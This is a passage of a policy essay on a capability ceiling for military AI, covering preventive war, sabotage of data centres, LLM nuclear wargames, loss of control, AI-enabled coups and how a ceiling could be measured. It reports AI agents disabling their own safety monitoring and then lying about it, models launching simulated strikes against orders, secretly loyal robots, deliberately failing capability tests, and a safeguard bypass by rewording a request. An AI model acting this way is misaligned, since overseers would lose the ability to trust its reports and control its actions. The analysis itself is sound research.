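A state that is falling behind might instead attack its rival's AI programme before it produces new weapons. Pruet and colleagues compare two ways AI might develop. If the benefits arrive gradually, the lagging state loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead can suddenly bring decisive advantage, the lagging state has a much stronger reason to attack. A ceiling that slowed the conversion of AI into weapons would move the world closer to the gradual case, at least for weapons that depend on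 secret military research.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would start such a war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not stop the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over seemingly harmless computing. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

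Hendrycks and colleagues cite an earlier example from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not go through with it, so the episode shows that leaders consider preventive attacks but can decide against them.

Racing is the more likely response, and states may race even if the threat is not real. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, regardless of what it can do. Pimpale expects worried states to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on *launch on warning*, which means retaliating before an incoming missile has landed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states that fear a disarming strike have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of one seriously. A false alarm could then start a war.

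This answers part of Fearon's and Sanchez's scepticism. They may be right that submarines will remain safe, but governments may still act as though they will not. However, better public evidence about what sensors can do might calm those fears more easily than a treaty would.

### What restraint by armed forces would change

A military-only ceiling would address a state's fear that a rival's weapons laboratories are about to produce something it cannot counter. It would give navies more time to make submarines quieter and governments more time to protect command systems. It would do much less about the fear of frontier AI itself, because the rival's civilians would still be running it.

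That difference matters most if the race is for superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner of such a race would dominate every field and that the loser would have no equivalent of a second strike. Waiting would then offer no protection. If governments see the race this way, slowing their weapons laboratories would not remove the main cause of the race.

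*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, checks built into AI chips, are meant to give states more direct assurance about what a rival's AI is doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two promises that these checks might support. States could promise that AI will not significantly change the balance of power between them, or only that their AI work will not undermine one another's nuclear deterrents. A military-only ceiling is better suited to the narrower promise, since civilian AI could still shift the balance of power by making one country much richer. If Fearon is right that wealth does not enable a country to overcome a secure nuclear arsenal, the narrower promise may be enough.

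The ceiling could be useful even if some fear remained. Patell and Guest suggest that states might not start a preventive war if they were somewhat more confident that a rival would not overpower them. But a ceiling can provide that confidence only if each side can see that the other is complying.

Pimpale also doubts that the leading state would agree. Pimpale argues that arms control has worked only when each side gave up about as much as the other, and a country with an AI lead would give up an advantage that its rival lacks. The United States has relied heavily on out-researching its rivals. In 2016 it spent about $78 billion on defence research and development, more than seven times the combined total of the other countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

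The leader could still gain from a limit if it expected its lead to be short, because a rival might steal its methods, catch up or attack before the lead became decisive. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues for a new détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control, and points out that the Cold War superpowers accepted limits on arsenals and nuclear tests. However, those limits did not require either side to stop its military from using a technology that its civilians used every day.

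### Faster defences, a secure lead or threatened sabotage

Sarah Kreps, also in the Perry World House collection, thinks that slowing down could be dangerous. In her view, the risk is greatest in the period before very capable AI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. Faster and more open development would shorten that period. A military-only ceiling could prolong it, because each government would have to keep guessing how quickly its rival could put civilian AI to military use.

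In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that speed leads companies and states to neglect safety and security. Kreps's case also depends on openness, and the collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely. Weapons laboratories are already secretive, so faster research there would probably give each side new weapons without either side learning much about the other's.

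Others want one side to build a lead so large that no rival would dare to start a war. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Such a lead might deter attacks once it existed, but pursuing it is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would see the project from satellites and would not wait for it to succeed. At most one side can win the race, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and it may not be the United States.

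Hendrycks and colleagues believe states already have a way to deter such projects, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. If one state tries to gain a monopoly on power through AI, its rivals can sabotage the attempt. They would begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the model's training or make its chips fail. If that did not work, they could openly attack cooling systems and power plants, or ultimately bomb the data centres. Each state knows its rivals could do this, so none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

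Burying the data centres would offer limited protection. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike while it was under way. They want states to agree not to fortify data centres. They base this proposal on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to retaliation.

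Threats of sabotage may be too unreliable to replace a ceiling as a way to prevent a race for dominance. Rendall and colleagues note that it is unclear whether cyber attacks would succeed, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Sabotage is also poorly suited to stopping weapons research. A laboratory designing a submarine sensor may need only to run an existing model, and Pruet and colleagues warn that discoveries made in a small data centre could be essentially invisible from outside. A rival would struggle to find the right target and hit it without damaging civilian services, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare.

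The threat of sabotage and a capability ceiling could work together. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections, which a ceiling would also need. But they doubt that voluntary pauses can work, because armed forces want exactly the dangerous capabilities that a pause would forbid. That objection applies at least as strongly to a ceiling that restricts only armed forces, so a ceiling would need penalties for violations as well as promises to comply.

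### Exposure to terrorists and states outside the agreement

A ceiling would slow military research on protection as well as on weapons. Fearon thinks the most worrying security effect of advanced AI will be helping small groups make biological, chemical and possibly radiological weapons. Deterrence offers little protection against a group with no territory to lose.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers would have the advantage in biology and in attacks on infrastructure. An engineered disease can spread faster than scientists can develop a treatment, and operators of power grids and water systems may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. A capability ceiling would not affect much of the work against these threats, because civilian companies make most vaccines and software fixes and could keep using the best AI. Military biodefence laboratories and the teams that protect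 military networks would lose access to it.

The same rule would let terrorists use better AI than the soldiers defending against them, unless civilian providers could identify and refuse dangerous users. Civilian agencies could take over some of the protective research, but armed forces would then depend on them for urgent work on secret systems.

A state that refuses to join the agreement could use a frontier model for weapons research while its neighbours kept to the ceiling. Pruet and colleagues report that only a few countries produce such models, though many groups are not far behind. Neighbours with secure nuclear forces could still deter an invasion, but those with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would be more exposed. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better AI could provide similar advantages. Signatories could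 agree to raise the ceiling together if an outsider exceeded it, provided they found out in time.

An exemption for all defensive research would defeat much of the ceiling's purpose. Missile interceptors are defensive, but they could make a first strike more attractive by stopping the retaliation. An exemption aimed at stability would cover work that helps weapons survive a first strike, such as quieter submarines, better decoys and isolated command systems. Undersea sensors would still be hard to classify, because a navy can use them to guard its own submarines or to hunt its rival's.

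## The arguments from escalation, loss of control and seizure of power

A capability ceiling would apply in headquarters and drone units as well as in weapons laboratories, so its supporters can also cite dangers that have little to do with the pace of weapons research. AI advisers might push a crisis towards war, armed forces might lose control of AI that directs weapons, and a leader might use AI to seize power without the consent of soldiers.

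Most writers on these dangers discuss military AI in general, and few consider a capability ceiling for military AI alone. Their evidence supports a ceiling only if the danger grows with the AI's capability. Otherwise a narrower rule, such as a ban on AI advice about nuclear strikes, would do as much good while restricting armed forces less.

### Escalation in simulated crises

Most of the evidence on escalation comes from games in which language models play the leaders of countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put eight copies of one model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 types of action, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The study tested five models in three situations: a peaceful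 start, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack. Each combination was run ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated later. They also built up their forces, although they could have disarmed. Nuclear attacks were a tiny share of all actions, at 0.21 per cent for GPT-3.5 after a peaceful start. But its eight countries took nearly 600 actions in each two-week simulation, so this came to an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any situation. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear attack for about 7 per cent of its actions. One reason it gave was "We have it! Let's use it."

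*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models, in which completing the task, avoiding harm and being honest were made to conflict. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, models deceived people and took catastrophic actions without being told to, and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning did not reduce these risks. Because Xu and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose such behaviour, the results do not show how often it would happen in ordinary service.

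*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the best-known simulation of 2026, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention before choosing an action, which did not have to match. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, mostly of battlefield weapons. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents that made its chosen action more extreme.

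No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline but in only 17 per cent of those without one, so anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with separate questions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the team varied by country and wording to make 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent.

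The answers were also unstable. For 24 per cent of the escalation questions, a model asked the same question five times chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

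### From simulated crises to real command

Payne's 95 per cent and Jensen and colleagues' 2 per cent differ partly because the first is a share of games and the second a share of choices. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices by the two sides together. If every choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the difference has to come from the design, since Payne's players faced a live opponent, random accidents and, in 12 of the games, a deadline.

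*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a smaller experiment in which two wargame designers had AI models play out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. The models avoided war, even after the designers gave one side extra battlefield nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The designers suspect that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than from a lasting tendency of the models, but they ran each version only a few times.

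It is also unclear what human leaders would have done in the same games. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons between models and people in realistic crises remain scarce, and Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Payne cites an earlier exercise simulating a US-China crisis, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

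In real headquarters, an officer would read the model's advice, question it and discuss it with colleagues. Payne told Axios that no one is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that strategists already use models for advice. The simulations can show what a model tends to recommend under stated conditions and how easily the recommendation changes, but not how often such advice would lead to war, which depends on how far officers trust it.

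Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that users can fix much of the problem themselves, and that calls to restrict models in national security are premature. They repeated the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, running it ten times for each change they tested. When they asked the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it launched no nuclear attacks. Making its answers less random reduced the score by up to 48 per cent.

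But an added instruction can also make a model more aggressive. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by 4 to 8 percentage points in three of the eight models. An officer who is losing a war is more likely to write that kind of sentence than a request for restraint. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their objectives, so an army might reject the calming instruction as too timid.

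This evidence supports rules about particular uses better than it supports a ceiling. In Rivera and colleagues' games, a ceiling between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have let armed forces use the model that launched nuclear attacks but not one that launched none. Xu and colleagues, however, found that better reasoning did not make models safer. Since capability and restraint have no consistent relation in these studies, the danger would be addressed more directly by a ban on AI advice about nuclear use, or by a requirement to test each model many times, with and without deadlines, before any headquarters uses it.

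### Loss of control over AI that directs force

People usually have time to correct an AI's mistake in an office, but a system that directs weapons may kill people before anyone notices its mistake, and the enemy may take it for a deliberate attack. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compared this danger to stock market crashes that trading programs caused faster than people could intervene. Exchanges can halt trading, but no authority could do the same for armies in a "flash war".

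Testing is harder too. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but Scharre points out that nobody has data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. KGB agents had an incentive to file reports whether or not they were true, so they fed the system worthless data that better analysis could not have corrected.

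In 1983 another Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. Scharre asks whether AI would have been wise enough to do the same. A highly capable model might well classify a warning of only five missiles as false, while a simple program would follow its rule. The risk of error is therefore a weak reason for a capability ceiling and a better reason to keep people in charge of nuclear launch, whatever AI they use. A ceiling would not prevent flash wars either, because fast reactions do not require frontier AI. Warships have had automatic missile defences since at least the 1980s, and an automated Patriot system was involved in friendly-fire accidents in 2003.

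Hidden aims make a stronger case for a ceiling. These are goals a system pursues that its operators did not intend and their tests failed to reveal. A more capable system can plan further ahead and find more ways around its controls. A system that only writes software would still have to break into military networks before it could use force, whereas one that already coordinates drones has weapons with which to stop people from shutting it down.

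Xu and colleagues' simulations give some evidence that capable models may disobey orders. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which real agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation. The cases do not prove that either agent had a hidden aim, but a commander who relies on similar monitoring to know when to call off an attack would be in danger whatever the cause.

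A military-only ceiling would still allow systems above it to run in civilian data centres, and one of those could try to take over weapons from outside. However, it would first have to get past the armed forces' security, whereas a system that already commands the weapons would not. A ceiling therefore closes the easiest route to a takeover, and it can do this without covering every military use. A model that helps a hospital ship order supplies poses less of this danger than one that assigns targets, provided it cannot reach the same networks. The fear of hidden aims is thus a reason to cap the capabilities of AI with access to weapons and command systems, but only a weak reason to cap those of all the AI an army uses.

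### Better AI and harm to civilians

A ceiling could lead to more civilian deaths if better AI would have prevented mistakes in war. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* predicts that advances in AI will make targeting more accurate and misidentification less common. It describes systems that use groups of sensors and patterns of movement to detect civilians passing through an area, recognise the symbols on humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack when they find a risk. If a ceiling forbids the best version, an army may fight the same war with one that detects fewer civilians.

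*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, by Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and may misidentify them in a desert. A more capable model with wider training might cope with the change, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that such failures remain a known problem as systems become more advanced.

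A recent test also casts doubt on whether general ability is enough to prevent targeting mistakes. The evaluation firm Vals showed Claude Opus 5.5 satellite images of Minab in southern Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military complex. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports that the model marked the school as a potential target in 22 of 32 ordinary trials. An American strike had hit the school on 28 February 2026, killing more than 150 civilians, mostly children. The test did not establish that Claude was involved in that strike. The published figures do not compare the model with an older one or a human analyst, so they do not show whether a capability limit would have made this mistake more or less likely. For such a site, an up-to-date map of schools might help a weaker model more than greater intelligence would.

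Greater accuracy may not reduce the total harm either, because AI also lets armies find and attack targets faster. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes and 10 per cent hit the wrong target. If better AI halves the error rate but the army now makes 300 strikes, the number that hit the wrong target rises from 10 to 15. The result depends on whether commanders use the time they save to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

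The humanitarian objection is strong against a total ban on military AI, which would remove even simple programs that recognise a hospital. It is weaker against a high ceiling, because armies could keep specialised programs for recognising images and storing lists of protected sites. The objection would grow stronger if general models became much better than those programs at telling civilians from soldiers. The states in the agreement could then allow a frontier model to cancel or delay an attack but not to propose one, which would protect civilians without letting the model find more targets.

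### Seizing power without soldiers' consent

A coup normally needs many people to arrest ministers, occupy television stations and pass on orders, and any of them may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explain how AI could remove this protection. A president or general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them, starting with planners and analysts, and later replace troops with robots and drones. Each replacement leaves one fewer person who could refuse an illegal order or warn the public. The plotters would not need to replace the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

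The plotters could also work for an AI developer. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which military robots are secretly loyal to the head of the company that made them. The robots pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. Or a small group could keep for itself an AI that is better than everyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and use this advantage to gain power gradually before openly taking control.

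One objection is that armies still depend on people and will for a long time. Scharre expects the change to large swarms of cooperating drones to take several decades, and points out that people control most of the drones in Ukraine remotely. Progress in AI may shorten that period, but someone still has to build, fuel and repair the machines. But a plot to seize power could become easier well before robots replace most soldiers, if AI took over the staff work that now lets many officers see what their superiors are planning.

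Another objection is that machines could be more reliable than people at upholding the constitution. Designers could train a military AI to refuse an order to arrest the legislature, and it would have no family or pension to lose by refusing. This safeguard works only if the designers want the AI to refuse and others can confirm that it will. The AI must also be capable enough to recognise an unlawful order, which a simple drone that fires at anything moving in a marked area is not. A low capability limit could therefore give a would-be dictator machines that carry out unlawful orders because they cannot recognise them.

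A military-only ceiling would make it harder to replace officers with AI, because planning and command require broad abilities. It would do little about simple armed robots. It would also not cover the head of an AI company, and might not cover the police or a presidential guard, depending on how the agreement defined armed forces. If the company kept its best model to itself and its head attempted a coup, the army might have to stop it with weaker AI. For this case, Davidson and colleagues recommend almost the reverse. They want developers to share frontier systems with several groups, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties.

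The danger of a coup is therefore a stronger argument for rules about who may command military AI than for a ceiling on its capability. For example, a law could require several officials from different institutions to approve any deployment of armed robots inside the country. It could also set a minimum number of human soldiers in units that guard the capital. Those rules would restrain both simple and advanced robots. A ceiling would add some protection by keeping more people in staff jobs, but only if it applied to every armed body the government controls.

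### Secrecy and restrictions on civilian research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that military demand for AI will also damage civilian science. Civilian advances in AI are easy to use in weapons, which gives governments a reason to control them for national security. Governments may stop researchers from publishing or travelling, and they already restrict exports of AI hardware. Armed forces may also draw researchers into secret work by funding university laboratories, which then have less freedom to choose their topics, staff and foreign partners.

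They propose binding bans on AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons and on AI systems that command human soldiers, and either a ban or tight limits on AI advice about nuclear strategy. They also argue that universities and companies should disclose military funding and keep civilian staff, models, infrastructure and money separate from military ones. None of these proposals limits how capable a military model may be, but a capability ceiling would need much the same separation.

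If armed forces could not use frontier models, they would have less reason to pay for them, recruit the people who build them or keep their design secret. A capability limit might also make civilian laboratories safer in wartime. Under Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker may treat a civilian object as a military target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that it is unclear how this rule applies to data centres and models with both civilian and military users. A data centre that served only civilians would have a clearer claim to protection.

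However, a ceiling would give governments a new reason for secrecy. If weapons designers could not use the best models, published civilian discoveries would become one of their main ways to keep up. A government that worried about a rival's missile laboratory would want to stop its own scientists from publishing results on heat-resistant materials. It might also restrict exports of chips and models for fear that the rival would secretly put them to military use. To keep civilian research open, the parties would have to promise separately not to classify it, and accept that each other's weapons designers would read the results.

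## Setting the level: how capable is too capable

Negotiators could set a capability ceiling in four main ways. They could cap the computing power used to train a model, cap its scores on tests, list the models that armed forces may use, or let armed forces use whatever civilians were using some years earlier. The parties would want to limit how much a model speeds up weapons research, but all four methods rely on a proxy that is easier to check and usually rises and falls with that speed-up. Armed forces would have good reason to look for models that stay within the ceiling but speed up weapons research more than the proxy suggests.

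| Type of ceiling | What the parties measure | Who measures it | Effect of never updating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations spent on training | The developer, with inspectors checking | It loosens, because the same compute buys more capability each year |
| Test scores | Performance on set tasks | Examiners whom both sides accept | It loosens, because users find new ways to get more from a model |
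| Approved list | The identity of the model | A joint technical body | Armed forces keep the same models while the civilian frontier moves away |
| Fixed delay | Time since civilians gained access | Anyone with a record of release dates | It rises by itself |

### Training compute

Engineers usually estimate training compute at six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 followed by 24 zeros.

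In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban anyone, civilian or military, from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to disclose its code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10²² it could train freely. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years.

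MIRI would prefer to limit capability itself, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. The developer can, however, calculate in advance how many operations the training will use.

These thresholds restrict training, so they would need rewriting for a military-only rule. MIRI would let people keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. A weapons laboratory mainly needs to run models, so a military version would have to ban it from using any model above the threshold, whoever trained it. Inspectors would then need reliable training figures for civilian models, and many companies do not publish such figures.

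A compute threshold also becomes a poor guide to capability within a few years. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Yet R1 scores 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and GPT-4 scores only 126. A military ceiling of 10²⁵ would therefore forbid GPT-4 but allow R1, the more capable model. The EU's AI Act already uses this figure, presuming that a model above 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). An American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ lapsed with the order that created it.

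Better algorithms explain much of this change. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a laboratory could then train it without telling anyone. At the fastest rate, the same drop would take less than 14 months.

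Besides restricting AI research, MIRI would let the head of the treaty's technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it. A cap on everyone's compute might also slow the erosion, since researchers have to run experiments to find better algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. A military-only limit would not do this, because civilian researchers would keep their chips.

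*Distillation*, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs, weakens the threshold further. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it can give developers comparable capabilities with much less compute, perhaps little enough to stay below legal thresholds. For example, a contractor's civilian division could ask a frontier model for a million worked solutions in aerodynamics, each 2,000 tokens long, and its missile division could then use them to train an existing model with 30 billion parameters. By the usual estimate, this training would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a twentieth of what MIRI would allow without notice. MIRI's treaty would also prevent anyone from training new and stronger models to learn from, whereas under a military-only ceiling civilian companies would supply better ones every few months.

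Training thresholds also leave out inference. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) therefore recommends counting inference in any measure of performance. For an army, that would mean limiting the number of chips it may use as well as the models it may run on them.

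In June 2026, Fujimoto and Benz proposed limiting compute for military AI alone. They acknowledge that compute limits on general-purpose models are contentious, partly because they might hold back innovation, and suggest that a limit confined to armed forces could avoid this. Their proposal depends on the hypothesis, which they have not tested, that compute is more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally. They call for experiments on how compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning.

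The answer may well differ between drones, strategic planning and weapons research. A drone can pick out targets with a small model on a cheap chip, so a compute limit might do little to make it safer. Strategic planning and weapons research depend more on the broad abilities that large training runs produce. But even if the experiments confirmed the hypothesis for those two uses, distillation and better algorithms would keep changing how much capability a given amount of compute provides.

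### Scores on tests

A ceiling on test scores would measure ability more directly. Examiners would give a model tasks such as writing simulation code or planning an experiment, and armed forces could not use a model that scored above an agreed mark. A high score is good evidence of ability, because a model that has solved a new problem can evidently solve others of that kind. A low score is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because the examiners may have worded the task badly, allowed too little time or left out a tool that the model needed.

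In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, Fable refused when a user asked it to hack a server, but when asked to fix a program's code, it found the weaknesses an attacker would need to know about. An examiner who tried only the first request would have learned nothing about how well Fable could find such weaknesses.

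Mowshowitz argues that nobody can separate the ability to attack software from the ability to secure it. A ceiling on only weapons-related skills would have the same problem. For example, a test of skill in designing heat-resistant ceramics would give the same result whether the ceramics were for a nose cone or a turbine blade.

A model can also become more capable after it has passed its test. *Fine-tuning*, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, that is less than 10²², so a laboratory could fine-tune it without reaching even MIRI's lower threshold. Ansari describes another way, in which users turn a model of modest ability into a powerful agent by giving it memory, outside resources and software that lets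 it act repeatedly on its own results.

A model that rarely solves a problem can solve it reliably if many copies try. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a design problem, and a computer can recognise a correct solution. Examiners who let the model try once will probably record a failure. A laboratory that runs 100 independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one solution.

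Examiners could allow for some of this by fine-tuning the model, giving it good tools and running it many times. They would then know roughly what people could get from it at the time, but somebody might find a better method a month later. The parties could set the limit well below the level that worries them, though nobody knows how large the margin should be.

A ceiling would also give a weapons laboratory a reason to want low test scores, and the laboratory could train its model to fail at anything that resembled a test. People who compile test results usually worry about exaggeration, because AI companies want high scores. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested another measure for tracking the frontier, the perplexity of its base models, which is how badly they predict text before the developer trains them to follow instructions. This avoids exam questions, but it leaves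 out whatever fine-tuning and tools add later, and a laboratory could still submit a doctored copy.

Tests may therefore be more useful for adjusting a ceiling than for defining one. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would test new models and change the compute thresholds in response.

### A list of approved models

An approved list would name the models that armed forces may use and forbid all others. The technical body would have to judge each model only once. Inspectors could then compare the digital fingerprint of the file on a military computer, a short code calculated from the whole file, with that of the approved model. A fine-tuned copy would no longer match, because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and therefore its fingerprint.

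A government would find it hard to prove that the approved file is the one in use. It could show inspectors the permitted file and run a different one after they left. Barnett considers containing dangerous AI by checking that chips run only approved models. But Ansari rates twenty ways of governing AI while it is running and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. The list would also have to cover tools, since new software around an approved model could let it do much more than it did when the technical body approved it.

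Removing a model from the list is harder than adding one. If the technical body approved a model and later found it too capable, the parties could order their armed forces to delete it, but Barnett warns that other states may be unable to verify that every copy is gone. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### A fixed delay behind the civilian frontier

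Inspectors could apply a fixed delay to a publicly released model knowing only when it came out. With a three-year delay, an army in December 2026 could use GPT-4 and any other model that companies had released by December 2023.

The parties cannot use a civilian release date to judge a model that an army trains for itself, because the model has none. They would need a score to compare it with the civilian models of three years earlier.

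For example, the ceiling could be set on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an arbitrary scale that Epoch AI fixes by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By late 2026 the record was 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. It had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a ceiling three years behind the record would be 42 points lower, at 132.

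That calculation allows armed forces a better model than a true three-year delay would. The record in December 2023 was GPT-4's 126, and the frontier was rising by only about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview became the first models to pass 132. A ceiling of 132 in December 2026 is therefore a delay of about two years and three months. A treaty could avoid this error by setting the ceiling at the record from three years earlier instead of subtracting an average rise.

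The gap between 132 and 174 would be very large in practice. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete about half the time. If that relationship held throughout, the best civilian model could complete tasks more than 300 times as long as a model at the ceiling could. For example, if a model at the ceiling could do work that takes a designer ten minutes, the best civilian model could do work that takes a designer more than a week.

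However, anyone can already download models that score above 132. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from August 2025, scores about 137. Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, scores 157. At the recent pace of progress, that is about 14 months behind the record of 174. A delay much longer than 14 months would therefore forbid soldiers to use a model that civilians can download.

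The scores are also too imprecise for some legal disputes. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for gpt-oss-20b runs from about 128 to 139, so an army could argue that the model's true score was below 132. A score can also change when the model has not. ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Epoch's September table gives 162.5. Epoch AI explains that it recalculates all scores together whenever it adds new results. It also adds new tests. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a single update that added seven. An army's model could therefore become illegal because Epoch added results from another model.

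If the parties wrote one fixed version of the index into the treaty, laboratories would know exactly which questions their models had to fail to stay under the limit.

### Narrow models for weapons design

A general ceiling would probably miss a model built only to design weapons. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field. It also requires results from at least four tests before it gives a model a score. A network that only predicts how explosives compress a warhead's core might be unable to take any of them, so it would have no score to compare with the ceiling.

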